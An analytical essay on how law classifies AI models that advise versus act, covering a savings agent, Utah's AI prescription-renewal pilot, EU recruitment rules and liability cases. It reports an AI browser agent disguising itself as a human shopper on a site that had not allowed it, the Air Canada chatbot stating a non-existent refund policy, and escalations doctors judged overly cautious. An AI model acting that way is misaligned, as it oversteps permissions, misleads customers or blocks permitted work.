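The "within limits" setting covers instructions that leave the assistant different amounts of choice. Suppose she writes, "Put £20,000 into fund A on 1 March." The assistant will act without a click, but it has nothing left to choose, so this is closer to executing an order. If she writes, "Put up to £20,000 into whatever suits me," the assistant chooses the fund, the amount and the day. A regulator would have to read the instruction to tell the two cases apart.

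### The prescription: whose click it is

The saver can approve a fund purchase because the money is hers. The man in Utah can't prescribe for himself, so he can only request a renewal when he clicks. For the "one click" setting to work, a licensed prescriber has to click to approve the renewal.

The FDA's discussion paper doesn't seem to cover approval by the patient. Crowell & Moring list two categories for software that takes action: supervised by a health professional, and fully autonomous. If only the patient approves a renewal, no professional is supervising it. The safer reading is that the renewal counts as fully autonomous, since a patient usually can't tell whether his kidneys can still handle the drug.

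Utah's pilot with Doctronic shows what the professional's approval adds. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and in 97% either the first doctor or a second one found renewal appropriate. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and neither doctor would find renewal appropriate for about 22 of them. On "within limits", nobody would stop those 22 before they reached the pharmacy.

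The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. The sample is small and the doctors work for Doctronic, so the percentages are a rough guide.

An assistant set to act within limits may also hand many requests back to people. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data Doctronic gave the state, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Whatever happened to the rest, classifying each request by what the software did with it makes more sense than classifying the whole product by its most independent setting.

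Accounts differ on how much checking there will be later in the pilot. Nonalgorithmic describes doctors reviewing the next 1,000 requests in each group of medicines after the AI has acted, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample. Either way, the renewal would still be an action rather than advice, because the patient may already have the tablets by the time of the review.

Doctronic can do this because Utah agreed by contract not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it keeps to the terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The general assistant has no such agreement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the pilot. That bears on Doctronic's risk of enforcement, but software that issues a prescription is still acting,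 whether or not a regulator objects.

### The applicants: the same class on every setting

The manager in Lyon gets the same answer three times because the AI Act classifies the assistant by its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* puts recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails in a single high-risk category. More generally, it holds that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Here the field and the applicants' rights already put the assistant on the high-risk list, so its external actions don't change its classification.

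The setting can still matter under data protection law. Suppose the manager chooses "one click", reads the top ten applications and rejects the other 30 together. Those 30 applicants have a good argument that a machine alone decided their cases, as it would have on "within limits". If he chose "suggest" and read all 40, their argument would be much weaker. The same errand can therefore be high-risk at every setting under one EU law, while its category under data protection law depends on the setting.

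### Ordering a car is not driving it

The woman in Bristol gives the assistant a hospital, a time and her father's name. The assistant chooses a taxi company and books the car. The car's own system steers, brakes and monitors the road, while a licensed operator oversees the journey. SAE International's taxonomy makes the same distinction by excluding trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the driving task.

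This holds even on "within limits", when the assistant books without asking. If it sends the car to the wrong entrance, her father may wait for an hour, and she may have a complaint under consumer law. But nobody has driven the car badly, and it would be strange to hold the assistant to the standard of a careful and competent driver.

California's wording leaves slightly more room for argument. If the driver's seat is empty, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage, which would normally be the taxi company. But if the woman owned the car and her assistant sent it out through an app, someone could argue that she had engaged it. Even then, the assistant would be the means she used, not the driver.

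The car errand is the easiest to classify because separate systems book the car and drive it. The other errands are harder when the assistant's suggestions can't easily be separated from its actions.

### Text that is itself an action

Suppose the assistant writes "We will not be taking your application further" to one of the 40 applicants. The message is a suggestion while it is in the manager's drafts folder, but if the assistant sends the same message, the applicant has been rejected.

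Likewise, a command to delete a folder does nothing when displayed on a screen, but deletes the folder when run in a terminal. Osmond and Jego use this point to criticize the US government's risk framework for AI, which describes AI systems as generating outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. They argue that an agent turns its reasoning into code that triggers outside systems without human review. The framework relies on testing outputs against a known baseline, which they think can't validate an agent that works out new sequences of steps as it goes. Testing can still measure how often an agent goes wrong on a set of tasks, but a test that checks only the agent's text will miss the effects of running it.

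Tests based on purpose or effect work well here. The rejection email is part of recruitment under the AI Act, and it has a significant effect on the applicant under Article 22 of the GDPR. This difficulty has never arisen under the EU's trading rules, because they classify an order to buy shares, which is also just a message, by who set its price and quantity.

A test that sorts outputs into information and action works less well. The FDA's grid counts prescribing as action, even though a prescription is text. But if the assistant texted the patient's wife to stop giving him his tablets, the message might count as strongly worded information, because she still has to act on it. This suggests that a better test is whether the output has an effect if nobody else does anything. That test separates a sent rejection from a draft, though it still classifies the text to the wife as advice.

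### A recommendation that no person reads

Now suppose the assistant recommends renewing the prescription instead of renewing it itself. It sends the recommendation in a form that the pharmacy's software can read, and that software is set to accept every recommendation it receives. The assistant has only given advice, but no person sees that advice before the software accepts it.

The US medical exemption can't apply, because no health professional reads the recommendation. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA's discussion paper says an output may be riskier if its user can't judge whether it is correct. That reasoning seems to apply when the user is a program, too. The pharmacy's software may reject a missing date or an impossible dose but still accept a renewal that is wrong for this man.

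The SCHUFA approach works too. A lender whose computer rejects everyone below a cut-off relies on the score even more than one whose staff nearly always follow it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They read the judgment as merging the first three when reliance on the output is decisive. They also allow for a planner, the part of an agent that chooses its next step, adopting a recommendation in place of a person. This helps locate the decision, which happens when the pharmacy's software accepts the renewal, even if a programmer settled months earlier that it always would.

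The UK's rules on investment advice fit this situation badly because they are designed for a client who hears a recommendation and then decides. If the saver's assistant recommends fund A to a program that buys it, there may be no point at which anyone advised the saver. Discretionary management would be a more accurate label for the combination, but only if the two programs are treated as one service.

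### One agent suggests and another executes

Different companies may run those two programs. Suppose the saver connected them in January and hasn't looked at either since. The company that picks the funds says it only makes suggestions, and the company that buys them says it only carries out instructions. Together they manage her money at their own discretion, but each can deny doing so because the other does half the work.

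The UK conduct rules classify what each company does, so they could miss what the two do together. A regulator might argue that the buying company knows its instructions come from software, or that the first company designed its suggestions for automatic execution. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on evidence of what each company knew.

Trading rules handle the split better. If both companies were investment firms in the EU and the orders went to an exchange, ESMA would treat the executing firm as trading algorithmically too, even if it only passed the orders on. The draft guidelines on the AI Act would treat linked systems as one system if their combined output served a high-risk purpose. That would cover a pair of agents that ranked and rejected applicants, but not the pair that bought funds, because buying funds isn't on the list of high-risk purposes.

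Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's distinction between provider and deployer breaks down in such cases. Their example is a business that puts a freely available language model in a loop and gives it access to a live database. This example is less difficult than they suggest, because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains, the Act treats the model and the agent built on it as separate things, which can have different providers. The business built the agent, so it would be the agent's provider.

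The objection is stronger when two finished agents connect during a task without anyone having built the combination. The assistant might find the buying service through a web search and start using it within seconds. In that case, the combination may have no provider for the Act to regulate.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain of records from the original data to the final effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For the saver, it could show that one agent chose fund A at 9:02 and another bought it at 9:03. A regulator would still have to decide whether choosing and buying the fund were one service or two.

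### Silence that counts as consent

On Tuesday evening the assistant sends the saver a message: "I'll move £20,000 into fund A at noon tomorrow unless you tell me not to." This is a suggestion she can refuse, but the assistant will move the money if she does nothing.

Under a default like this, the assistant will probably move money without the user's knowledge sooner or later, even if she reads most of its messages in time. If it sends one such message a month and she has an 80% chance of reading each in time, the chance that she misses at least one over a year is about 93%.

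The UK's two data protection tests would give different results if such a default produced a decision about a person, such as rejecting an applicant unless the manager objected. An unread message could satisfy the test for the intelligence services, since the manager had an opportunity to object. It would fail the test for ordinary companies, because a manager who never opened the message wasn't meaningfully involved.

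The idea of discretion helps less, because a manager with discretion acts without asking each time and this assistant does ask. The most sensible reading is that a question doesn't count as asking if not answering has the same effect as saying yes. Mills expects the same difficulty as consent becomes "more continuous and conditional", with people setting boundaries in advance instead of approving each step.

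Vehicle law treats silence more carefully. If the person inside a self-driving car ignores a request to take over, the car must deal with the situation safely and may not treat her silence as permission to carry on. The assistant could follow the same principle by leaving the money where it is until its user answers. That would suit a £20,000 purchase better than an electricity bill, because not paying the bill could leave her without power.

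### Small steps that leave one realistic choice

The assistant could also get the saver's money into fund A without buying the fund unasked. On Monday it gives notice on her savings account, which pays 4% interest. On Wednesday it opens an account with an investment company and transfers the £20,000 there, where it earns nothing. On Friday it recommends fund A and waits for her click.

She can refuse, but her old account has closed, and each week she waits costs her about £15 in lost interest at 4%. The other funds on offer all come from the company the assistant chose on Wednesday. By the time the assistant gives its advice, its own actions have made one answer much more convenient than the others.

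A test based only on the final order misses this. Under the conduct rules, the saver received a recommendation and accepted it. The earlier steps look like paperwork, which she may well have allowed the assistant to do. The European Commission's draft approach to linked actions is more useful because it is based on what they achieve together, but it would apply only if they served a purpose on the high-risk list. If the manager's assistant archived 25 of the 40 applications and then recommended someone from the remaining 15, that approach would cover both the archiving and the recommendation.

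Gathering information can narrow a choice just as effectively. In the Utah pilot, doctors used the information the AI had collected to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains what a record of dispensed medicines may leave out that the usual doctor's full medical record would include. The dispensing record may lack recent kidney tests, which matter for some blood-pressure drugs, and the trend in the patient's blood pressure, which could show that the current dose now pushes it too low. Without that information, a doctor could review everything the AI had collected carefully and still approve an inappropriate renewal.

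*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. If the assistant always renews the man's prescription on time, he may also lose the appointment at which someone would have measured his blood pressure.

The US medical exemption deals with part of this problem, because the FDA wants software to alert the doctor when information is missing from the patient's record. But this only helps with gaps the software can detect, which excludes a blood-pressure reading that nobody took because the patient had no reason to come in.

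### Advice that settles the outcome

When set to "suggest", the assistant takes no steps, but its advice may be so persuasive that the saver's decision is a formality. According to Mills, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. This trust doesn't prove that people follow the advice, but it is a reason not to assume that they treat a chatbot's answer as one opinion among several.

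*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, includes a guideline for judging whether the AI has started to direct someone's choices. A user keeps full agency only by "actively making decisions"; being able in theory to reject the advice isn't enough. Numbered instructions are one warning sign. The guideline applies to the whole conversation, so a refusal at the end doesn't undo a pattern in which the AI gives guidance, the user accepts it and the AI gives more.

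This standard is stricter than most of the legal tests are about advice. But it was written for sorting conversations and would be hard to use as a rule. A person who asks for numbered instructions on moving her savings may have already decided to move them, and then the instructions help her carry out her own choice.

A high rate of agreement is also poor evidence of persuasion, because people follow good advice for good reasons. To test for persuasion, a provider could find 200 savers for whom funds A and B are equally suitable, and recommend A to a random half and B to the rest. If 90 of the 100 savers who were recommended A chose it, and only 12 of the 100 who were recommended B chose A, the recommendation would have changed the choice of about 78 people in every 100. If the figures were 55 and 45, most savers would have been making up their own minds.

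Showing sources can add to the effect, as it did in the trial with dermatology doctors. Showing them could therefore both meet the US medical exemption's condition on independent review and make the software more persuasive.

The trading rules can miss persuasion. If a trader is convinced by the assistant's argument for buying 5,000 shares and enters the order herself, the firm's records will show an order set by a person.

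Rules based on influence, such as Colorado's law and the SCHUFA judgment, do better. But they are harder to apply to one saver making a single choice than to an organisation making thousands of decisions, because nobody can observe what the saver would have done without the advice.

The UK's conduct rules avoid that problem, because a firm's duty to check suitability doesn't depend on how persuasive its advice was. That duty would be the most useful protection for the saver in Manchester if it applied to the company that provides her assistant.

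## Who answers for harm when one party advises and another acts?

Suppose the saver in Manchester takes the assistant's advice, puts her £20,000 into fund A and loses half of it. The company that provides the assistant can say that she chose the fund, and she can reply that she did so only because the assistant told her it would suit her. If the assistant had picked and bought the fund without asking her, the company couldn't point to her choice, so whether the assistant advises or acts can affect who bears the £10,000 loss.

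Businesses can blame each other in the same way. If a doctor accepts a diagnostic program's mistake, the hospital can blame the program and the developer can blame the doctor. English law handles this well when the hospital and developer were both careless, because the patient can recover full damages from either, and whoever pays can claim a share from the other. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer of an AI tool, though it may seek a contribution.

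The patient is in a weaker position if the developer and the doctor both behaved reasonably. The developer may have had good reason to expect a doctor to check the output, and the doctor may have had good reason to trust it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, thinks a hospital would probably still be liable, because it can't delegate its duty to treat patients safely. Most businesses that use AI don't owe such a duty to the people they affect.

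The UKJT published its final statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

### Liability for bad advice

The leading English case on careless advice is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference. The client went out of business and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on the advice, even without a contract between them. The agency's claim still failed, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

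Later legislation lets courts disregard unreasonable disclaimers, so a disclaimer under a chatbot's answer may not protect the provider. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT thinks a company could be liable for a chatbot's careless statements if they are made on the company's behalf or if the company adopts them. That would usually cover a bank chatbot's statements about the bank's own accounts. It is less clear whether a general assistant's recommendation of fund A is made on its provider's behalf.

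Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, a drug company generally has to warn the doctor, rather than the patient, about a prescription drug's risks. If it warns the doctor properly, it can usually defeat a patient's claim that nobody warned him. The reasoning is close to that of the medical software exemption, since both rely on a professional who understands the information and knows the patient.

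The doctrine is weaker when a company markets directly to patients. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let the maker of a contraceptive implant rely on it after the company had advertised to women. A company whose chatbot advises patients directly has no doctor to shift responsibility to. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pending lawsuit by a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could argue that he made that decision himself, and a court would have to decide how much the advice contributed to it.

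### Liability for a defective product

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for personal injury and some property damage caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. For purely financial losses, a claimant usually has to rely on a contract or prove negligence. The saver's loss is financial, so the Act wouldn't help her whether the assistant recommended the fund or bought it.

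The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime* notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after that date. People can claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume that it was. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent deleted their photographs, but not if it put their savings into the wrong fund.

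These rules don't clearly cover advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours. The author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her ankle. The Court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. It was applying the old Directive, but the new one also excludes information as such. Because the new Directive does cover software, it isn't clear how it would treat a chatbot that gave the same advice. The claim would be much easier if a robot had caused the injury by applying the horseradish itself.

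Britain may move in a similar direction. In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed treating software and AI systems as products, compensating people for destroyed data and letting courts presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

### Liability for an agent's acts

An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause at work, even if it chose and trained them well. The same approach could apply to AI agents. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one.

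The UKJT disagrees, at least about current English law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, in the UKJT's view, a company can be liable for someone else's wrong only if that someone is a legal person, and an AI isn't one. Suppose a warehouse's well-tested AI agent directs a lorry to the wrong bay and the lorry crushes a stranger's van. The warehouse would have to pay if a careless employee had given that direction, but because an AI agent gave it, the van's owner would have to show that the warehouse itself had been careless.

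The practical difference may be modest. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Sending a lorry to the wrong bay is easy to foresee. But agents also do things nobody expected, and treating the agent as an employee would then protect the stranger better.

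#### UK consumer law

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the March 2026 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), treats an AI agent like an employee in a business's dealings with its own customers. The UKJT rejects that comparison for private claims. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

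The CMA's guidance covers advice as well as action. One example is an agent that processes refunds and must respect customers' legal rights. Another is a comparison service whose agent recommends the cheapest deals but doesn't act on them. Its results must be accurate, and the business must disclose how much of the market the agent searched. That would have helped the household whose agent missed the cheapest electricity supplier. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it shows what the CMA expects when it enforces the law.

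#### California's ban on one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), identified no defendant who had won with that argument, so the legislature acted before the defense was known to have succeeded.

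Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would also keep out evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. The final statute expressly allows such evidence. That is fair to defendants, but it lets a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to the forbidden argument that the agent did it by itself. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

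#### Contracts that agents make

An agent's mistake often takes the form of a contract. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a contract isn't invalid solely because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

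Attribution is the harder part. Under ordinary agency law, a person is bound by what she authorised and by what she led the other side to believe she had authorised. If she gives an AI agent her shop login and card details, the seller has good reason to think that its orders are hers. According to Reed and colleagues, a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body on trade law, would hold the user to the transaction unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This protects an honest seller, but not one who notices that the agent has ordered thousands of the same item for a small flat and ships them anyway.

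### What courts have decided

In LG München I (2026), the newest of the main decisions, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable on 28 May for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One summary had falsely linked a publishing company to subscription scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for search engines. The court also rejected Google's defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

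That result is sensible because the readers who could check the summary weren't the people it harmed. The publisher was in much the same position as the loan applicant whom SCHUFA scored. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, 2026), and Google said it would challenge it (TechCentral, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*, 2026).

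Baker McKenzie describes a US case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human shopper. The customers had given the agent permission, but the marketplace hadn't. A district court temporarily blocked the agent, but that order is on hold during an appeal. If the marketplace wins, a user's permission won't be enough to make an agent's actions lawful on someone else's website.

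In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It argued that he should have followed a link to the correct rules. According to the British Columbia tribunal, it also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Business Law Today adds that the tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one part of a company's website against another.

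The tribunal didn't have to consider the company that built the chatbot. Meghan Bridges, a Canadian litigator, said in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* that the big unanswered question is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer it has no contract with.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. To assess whether anyone knew of the mistake, the court asked what the programmer of the program that profited had known when he wrote it. That approach works for a fixed set of instructions, but with an AI agent, there may be no programmer who thought about prices.

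### A £5,000 mistake under three rules

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an agent to order a made-to-measure wardrobe for an alcove 204 cm wide, but the agent enters 240 cm. The wardrobe costs £5,000, about what she expected. The furniture maker builds it exactly as ordered, so it doesn't fit. British shoppers can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover goods made to their measurements.

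A legislature could make any of three parties pay first: the woman who delegated the task, the card company that handled the payment, or a company named in advance as responsible, like the authorised self-driving entity in British vehicle law.

| Who pays first | What that party would have reason to do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Check the order, set a lower spending limit or stop using the agent for large purchases | She can't repair the agent |
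| The card company | Ask for confirmation of large payments, or block agents | It can't see the measurements |
| The named company | Compare each order with the user's message, correct the fault for everyone and buy insurance | It needs records to show what she asked for |

Some invented figures show how much the choice could matter. Suppose people use the agent for 100,000 such orders a year, and it makes this kind of mistake in 100 of them, which together cost £500,000. Automatically comparing each order with the user's message costs 20p an order, or £20,000 a year, and catches 80 of the mistakes, preventing £400,000 of losses. If users instead spend five minutes checking each order and value their time at £15 an hour, the checking costs £125,000. If they catch half the mistakes, they prevent £250,000 of losses. Each check prevents more loss than it costs, but the company can prevent more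 harm for much less money.

One advantage of making the user pay is that she knows the width of her alcove and has every reason to get it right. Under present English law, the loss would probably fall on her first anyway. She is likely to be bound by the order and would then have to claim against the agent's provider for failing to take reasonable care, which many people wouldn't bother to do.

**Making the card company pay** works badly here, because if the company asked her whether she wanted to pay a furniture maker £5,000, she would say yes. It works much better if a scammer tricks the agent into sending £5,000 to a new account, because a bank can notice that the account is new and hold the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of that kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. EU trading rules similarly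 place duties on the firm that executes another company's order.

The drawback is that a firm in this position can protect itself by refusing agents altogether. In October 2026, several large US banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026). Many customers had been giving agents their passwords. *Banks are locking out AI Agents* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that under US payment rules, sharing a password can shift the loss from the bank to the customer. These banks are blocking agents even though customers may bear some of the losses, and making the banks pay would give them another reason to do so.

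**Making a named company pay** puts the loss on a party that can correct the fault, and it saves the woman from working out which of several suppliers caused it. Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on one party, because the developer of the underlying model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the business that adapts it for a known use may not know those weaknesses. They would keep the business using the AI primarily responsible and give its suppliers duties that match what each knew and could have prevented.

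The objection is a good reason to let the named company recover money from its suppliers, but not to make the woman in Leeds work out each company's share of the liability. Companies can already divide the risk among themselves through indemnities and liability caps, as the law firm Ashurst points out.

If a company always paid in full, its users might stop checking anything. English courts can deal with this through contributory negligence. Suppose the agent had shown the woman "width: 240 cm" and she had approved it without reading. A court might decide that she was 25% responsible and award her £3,750. The UKJT cites failing to step in when errors first appear as an example of such fault, and notes that contributory negligence can reduce a claim but never extinguish it.

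### Whether ordinary liability is enough

Contributory negligence suggests that the law could work without distinguishing advice from action. A court can ask what the provider should have done, what the user should have noticed and how much each contributed, without classifying the wardrobe agent. The user's approval affects the result but doesn't settle it. In *Benavides*, for example, a jury gave Tesla a third of the responsibility even though its system was legally only assisting the driver.

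The UKJT argues more broadly that existing English law can deal with harm caused by AI. It sees no conceptual reason why negligence law can't apply, and suggests that courts could relax the usual proof of causation when several careless parties contributed to one harm. That could help with linked agents, where nobody can show which company's mistake was decisive. Relying on negligence law also spares careful companies the cost of a licence or an assessment, and the law still applies when a product changes from suggesting actions to taking them.

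The argument is strongest for losses like the wardrobe, which are large enough to complain about and small enough for a company to pay. But liability law distinguishes advice from action more than the argument's supporters imply. A claim over bad advice usually requires that someone reasonably relied on it, and the horseradish case shows that advice can fall outside product liability where a harmful object would not.

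A more basic objection is that liability applies only after the harm is done. A court can award money after an agent empties an account or recommends the wrong drug, but it can't restore someone's health. Supporters of liability reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand, which is often true, but less so for a company that couldn't pay the full amount. If a start-up with £2 million in assets operates an agent that could cause £50 million in losses, it has little financial reason to worry about the last £48 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to price the risk.

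Hardly anybody will sue over a small loss, even when the total harm is large. If a shopping agent quietly steers 200,000 people to a product that costs each of them £40 too much, they lose £8 million in total. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over chatbots' careless statements may be impractical to litigate for this sort of reason. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but most people in his position would probably have given up.

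Regulators can act on scattered losses without waiting for a victim to sue, and the CMA can do so by fining businesses. Group claims are another possibility. The Law Commission planned to start work in autumn 2026 on whether consumers should be able to bring class actions, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England & Wales announces a review*. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's approach to AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).
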